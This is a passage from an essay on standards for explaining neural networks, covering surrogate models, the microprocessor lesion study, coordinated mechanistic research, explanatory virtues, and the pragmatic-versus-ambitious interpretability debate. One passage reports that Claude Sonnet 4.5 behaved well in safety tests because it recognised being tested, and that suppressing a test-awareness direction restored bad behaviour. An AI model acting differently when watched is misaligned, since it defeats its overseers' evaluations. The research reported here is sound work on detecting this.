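| Linear formula fitted to the real costs | 78% |
| Linear formula fitted to the network | 67% |

The last figure is surprisingly low. If both formulas were the best possible fits to the same data, the gap of 11 percentage points would mean that most of the network's remaining 13 per cent error followed a linear pattern, which training should have removed. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the formulas. But even a formula that reached 78 per cent would miss everything the network had learned beyond a linear rule.

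In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas and tested it both there and in the richest areas. A linear surrogate accounted for roughly 65 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions in both. The surrogate predicted real prices worse than the network did in the middle-income areas but better in the richest ones, where the network's error was much larger. Someone using the surrogate to find where the network goes wrong would therefore have underestimated its errors in the richest areas.

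## Integrative understanding: combining partial accounts

A linear formula can closely imitate a network that predicts house prices and still mislead people about where the network goes wrong. More facts about the network, such as which inputs influenced each prediction, might not help if nobody can see how they fit together. Under the integrative standard, an explanation should let people see those connections. The standard therefore depends on what understanding is and how to tell whether someone has it.

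### Knowing facts and understanding a subject

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student says that increasing carbon dioxide causes global warming. She is right, but she may only have memorised the answer. To understand why the planet is warming, she needs a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect and connects carbon dioxide to temperature.

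For de Regt, understanding also depends on whether a theory is *intelligible* to the people who use it. One sign is that they can anticipate its consequences without a full derivation. Someone who understands the billiard-ball model of a gas, for example, can tell that a smaller container means more impacts on the walls and so a higher pressure. Intelligibility varies with time and training. In the seventeenth century, scientists could make sense of mechanics only if bodies pushed one another by contact, but after Newton's success, later scientists accepted forces that act at a distance.

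In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) distinguish understanding why something is the case from *objectual understanding*, which is understanding a whole subject. A passenger may understand why one train was late, but someone who understands the subway system can also work out how closing a station would affect the other lines. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability is about objectual understanding, because "why?" is only one of several kinds of question people have about a network.

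Understanding in this sense is an ability, so researchers can test for it. Páez describes an experiment in which people received advice from an AI system along with different kinds of explanation. Rules helped them identify which factor had decided a piece of advice, but did not help them predict the system's advice in new situations, which is the ability most users would want. Examples of what would have changed the advice did not help with either task.

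### A chip that engineers already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system whose workings were already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor at every moment and remove any of them.

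Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the rest stopped only one or two games. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results like those of a brain lesion study might conclude that some transistors in the last group were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
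|---|---|---|
| Remove each transistor | Some removals stop only one game | The transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add, that this game happens to need |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors' activity varies with brightness | These transistors do not represent brightness |
| Look for the main patterns in the whole chip's activity | The patterns include the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but hard to recognise without knowing the design |

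The results were accurate, but they did not reveal how the chip processes information. Engineers understand it as a few units that store numbers, do arithmetic and decode instructions. They also know the order in which these units operate, so they can predict what the chip will do with a program nobody has run.

Combining the results would not have been enough. If one transistor was necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and its activity also varied with brightness, the two findings together might suggest that the transistor draws the barrels. That explanation would be more detailed than either finding but further from the truth. An interchange intervention could do better, since copying a number from another run into the arithmetic unit should change the sum in a predictable way. But researchers would have to hypothesize that the unit adds before they could predict the change.

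The comparison with networks is imperfect because people designed the chip in separate units, and training may not produce separate units in a network. Even so, the study suggests that full access to a network may not make it easy to understand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be easier to understand than organisms because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems, but the chip has all these advantages too.

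### From separate methods to a whole system

Kästner and Crook think the remedy is to coordinate methods instead of applying them one by one. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Most methods for explaining AI answer a narrow question about a particular output, such as which part of a picture influenced it.
2. A collection of such answers does not show how the network's parts work together.
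3. People who want a network to be safe have to anticipate what it will do with new inputs, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all.
4. To anticipate this reliably, they need to know how the parts work together.
5. Biologists find out how an organism's parts work together by coordinating several strategies. They break an activity into smaller tasks, look for the part that does each one, and check the result by experiment.
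6. Researchers should therefore study networks in this way too.

Kästner and Crook illustrate the third and fourth steps with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would point to the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones. An airport scanner with the same weakness could miss a weapon.

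Their main example of coordination is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on curves in the image network InceptionV1. The researchers generated the images that activated each neuron most strongly, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. They found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine the edges into lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. To check whether the neurons detected curves in general or only particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference to their responses. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded much as the original did.

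The last test is the most impressive, because nobody could build a working chip from a list of the transistors that *Donkey Kong* needs to run. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe its method.

These examples support coordination better than they support the fourth step. Curve detection involves only about 1 per cent of InceptionV1's weights, and a single discovery about CLIP's neurons was enough to predict its mistakes with labels. Partial knowledge can therefore prevent some failures. A better reason to want an account of the whole network is that partial knowledge can't rule out others.

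Kästner and Crook accept that their approach takes more time and money than applying separate methods and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They expect some findings to carry over from one network to another. They also see an advantage in the delay, because a slower introduction of AI would give political institutions time to respond.

### Choosing between rival accounts

Coordinated research can still produce conflicting accounts. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a case in which two teams seemed to have valid but inconsistent explanations of the same network. The network's task was to combine two operations into one. For example, shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network has to find that shuffle among the 120 possible ones.

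Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a grid of numbers, multiplies the two grids and selects the shuffle that best matches the result. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that the network sorts shuffles into groups, such as the 24 that put card 3 on top. If the first shuffle moves card 3 to second place, and the second shuffle moves the second card to the top, the answer must belong to that group. Combining several such groups leaves only one possible answer.

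To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Several have exact definitions. An explanation *E* is *accurate* to the extent that it makes the observed data probable. Its *co-explanation* measures how much better it accounts for the data together than separately:

co-explanation = log [*P*(all the data | *E*) / product of *P*(each item | *E*)]

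Suppose a network answers "yes" to ten similar questions. On one account, a single mechanism determines all ten answers, and it was equally likely to make them all "yes" or all "no". On a rival account, the network learned each answer separately, and each was equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Both accounts give each "yes" a probability of 1/2, but the probability of all ten is 1/2 on the first account and 1/1,024 on the second. The first account's co-explanation is therefore 9 bits (using logarithms to base 2), and the second's is zero. The first account is also riskier, because a single "no" among the "yes" answers would refute it.

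Other virtues include *fruitfulness*, which is success with new data, and *simplicity*. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change improves its score, calculated by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, both in bits. For example, if an exception for one awkward case adds 12 bits of complexity but raises the logarithm of accuracy by only 3 bits, the score falls by 9 bits.

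For the card shuffles, neither account is better on every virtue. The grid account is more unifying, because it includes the rotations in the clock account of modular addition as a special case. The group account does not fit a clock with 59 hours, since 59 is prime and the hours can't be divided in the required way. But it makes more specific predictions about individual neurons, namely that they should respond to some groups and not to others.

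Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour *compact proofs*, a method that takes several virtues into account. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. They could instead check all 14,400 pairs of shuffles without using any explanation, but a good explanation lets them prove nearly the same bound with less computation.

Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this method in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They couldn't prove a useful minimum accuracy from the earlier explanations alone, so they developed a fuller account that brings the two explanations closer together. This let them prove at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on shuffles of five objects. Their work is a good example of what the integrative standard recommends, and the proof gives a reason to believe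 the combined account beyond its plausibility.

The virtues are harder to apply to larger networks. Simplicity can be measured by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think circuit research neglects unification, because researchers usually study each task separately even when several tasks use the same parts of the network.

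### Whether theories of explanation apply to networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, but Páez doubts that philosophers' accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks. He is responding to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argue that complexity never makes something unexplainable. On their view, if a network's weights and input logically entail its output, listing them explains the output, however long the list.

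Páez has three main objections:

- A scientific law is general, but a list of weights consists of particular facts about one artefact.
- Nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well.
- A network's operations are mathematical, so any talk of causes inside it is only an analogy.

The first is a good objection to treating the weights as laws, but many explanations in biology describe a mechanism without citing a law. The second confuses which weights would fit the training data with which weights the network has. Many settings may fit the data, but anyone with a copy of the network can read its actual weights. Outsiders do face this problem with closed networks, because they can't read the weights. As for the third, a running network is a physical process, and replacing one of its values can change the output. Páez himself thinks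 a theory based on what would happen under different conditions suits AI better than the causal theories he rejects.

He proposes giving up the search for a definition of "explanation" and asking whether people understand the network well enough to use it. A simplified stand-in for the network need only be "true enough" for their purpose. This is close to the integrative standard, and one advantage is that researchers can test whether a stand-in works for doctors, engineers or the public.

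People can succeed with a false account. Sailors can find their position by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the earth. This works well at sea, but it would be no use for planning a flight to Mars. Someone who predicts a network's answers to ordinary requests may be relying on a similarly false account, and may discover this only when an unusual request arrives. A feeling of understanding is even weaker evidence than successful prediction, since a false story can be just as satisfying as a true one.

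### Networks as patchworks

An account that joins everything together could also be false because the network itself is disjointed. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), compares a student who memorises separate sums with one who learns the rule for carrying. He argues that networks usually resemble the first student, for three reasons:

- *Availability*: a large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of them disorderly. Networks can even learn to reproduce completely random labels.
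- *Discoverability*: training makes many small adjustments, so it tends to find solutions for particular kinds of input before it finds a general rule. An image network may learn to rely on the background of a picture instead of the object in it.
- *Stability*: once a patchwork gives the right answers in training, the usual measure of error provides little reason to replace it with something tidier.

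The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition shows both outcomes. It first memorised its training sums, about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible, and did no better than chance on the others. Much later, it quite suddenly began to get the others right too, a change known as *grokking*. Freeborn attributes the change partly to a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions even after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training sums. Grokking also requires the task to have a simple rule that the network can represent.

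Training doesn't specifically push large language models to find a simple rule for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues, whom Freeborn cites, found that they rely on a "bag of heuristics", including neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. The contrast fits Freeborn's theory but doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of network also differ in size, training data and how they represent numbers.

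Freeborn acknowledges that a network can have locally separate pieces without being a patchwork. For example, the output of the toy network, *y* = *a* − 2*b*, follows three straight lines. If *s* is the sum of the inputs, *y* is 0 when *s* is negative, *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 2 − *s* when *s* is above 1. Yet a single rule covers all the inputs the network is meant to receive.

Integrative understanding is also possible when a network is a patchwork of separate mechanisms, since an account can describe each mechanism and how their results combine. Lindsey and colleagues explained Claude's addition this way, describing one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that determines its last digit. The account would misdescribe the network only if it replaced these paths with a single procedure. But if a network used ten thousand unrelated rules of thumb, even an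 accurate account might be too long for anyone to hold in mind.

Freeborn's argument also weakens the case for treating simplicity as a sign of truth. A simple account of a network is more credible if training favoured simple solutions and the task has a simple rule. If neither is true, researchers have reason to distrust an account that seems too simple.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

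Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Sparse autoencoders still made substantial errors, self-repair made interventions hard to interpret, and language models increasingly relied on long chains of written reasoning and outside tools. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

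The team instead chooses a problem that matters for safety and a *proxy task*, a measurable test of progress on it, then tries the simplest methods first. The researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a network's activations. They learned more by testing what the features were useful for. The features helped them discover unexpected things inside networks. The team had also predicted that the features would make classifiers more reliable on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

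Their leading example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero because the network had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, and subtracted it from the activations. Bad behaviour then appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. This showed that the original result was misleading, even though the researchers understood very little of the network. Google DeepMind adds that it is hard to be sure that such a change comes from reduced awareness of the test rather than a side effect of the intervention.

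Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can take many experiments and leave a misleading picture. Someone who can inspect the whole program may immediately notice several false assumptions. Gao also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems may be very different from current ones.

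Gao points to progress in finding simpler circuits. The 2022 circuit for identifying an indirect object had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new networks to have few connections, so the two results are not directly comparable. Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of.

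One reader objected that full understanding is impossible because a network contains more detail than any person can take in. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure in the network that could change the answer. The reader added that if Gao would settle for less than certainty, his programme would differ little from the pragmatic one.

The two sides agree on much. Gao also wants measurable progress, and Google DeepMind doesn't want all ambitious research to stop. They disagree mainly about whether to judge that research by its usefulness for present tasks. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the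 machine or to improving a score.

New results have not settled the matter. Nanda did not think that Cammarata's October 2026 audit of neurons changed the big picture, and a researcher quoted by thezvi listed Gao among those who thought the work merely "fine". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a different goal, a mathematical theory of how training shapes networks in general. Such a theory would relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology.

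Each programme only partly fits one of the two standards. Gao's proposed tests are close to the one-to-one standard, because they replace a network's activations with values predicted from the explanations and check whether the network still works. The pragmatic programme accepts partial accounts, as the integrative standard does, but does not require combining them. Kästner and Crook would object to it for the same reason they object to other piecemeal methods.

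### What a safety guarantee would need

Nanda says in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic way to understand networks well enough for the robust guarantees some people want. Such a guarantee covers every input, including those nobody has thought of, so it depends on the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out.

Suppose a network must never reveal a password, and it refuses a request whenever a certain score is positive. The mechanism that researchers understand adds at least 3 to the score on every password request. The rest of the network usually changes the score by about 0.1. If researchers can prove that the rest never lowers the score by more than 2, then the score on password requests is always at least 1 and the network always refuses them. But if the rest could lower the score by 4 on some password requests, researchers have no guarantee,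 even if such requests are extremely rare.

The one-to-one standard would not provide this guarantee, because it allows the explanatory model to cover only part of the network. A one-to-one match is also unnecessary for the guarantee, since researchers could prove a limit on the combined effect of a thousand neurons without knowing what any of them does. The integrative standard doesn't provide the guarantee either, because an account can make sense of the whole network without ruling out a rare exception.

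People can guarantee how a small enough network behaves on a task without understanding it, by checking every input, such as all 12,769 sums in the modular addition task. This is impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. Compact proofs could in principle avoid checking every sequence, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that nobody yet knows how to get useful results from them for much larger networks. The theory that Simon and colleagues hope for would not provide a guarantee by itself, because it is meant to predict average behaviour more than to bound the worst case.

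Researchers also have to say exactly what the network must not do. They can define "never outputs this password" precisely enough to prove that the network meets the requirement. "Never deceives anyone" is much harder to define, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the listener already believes and how they will interpret it.
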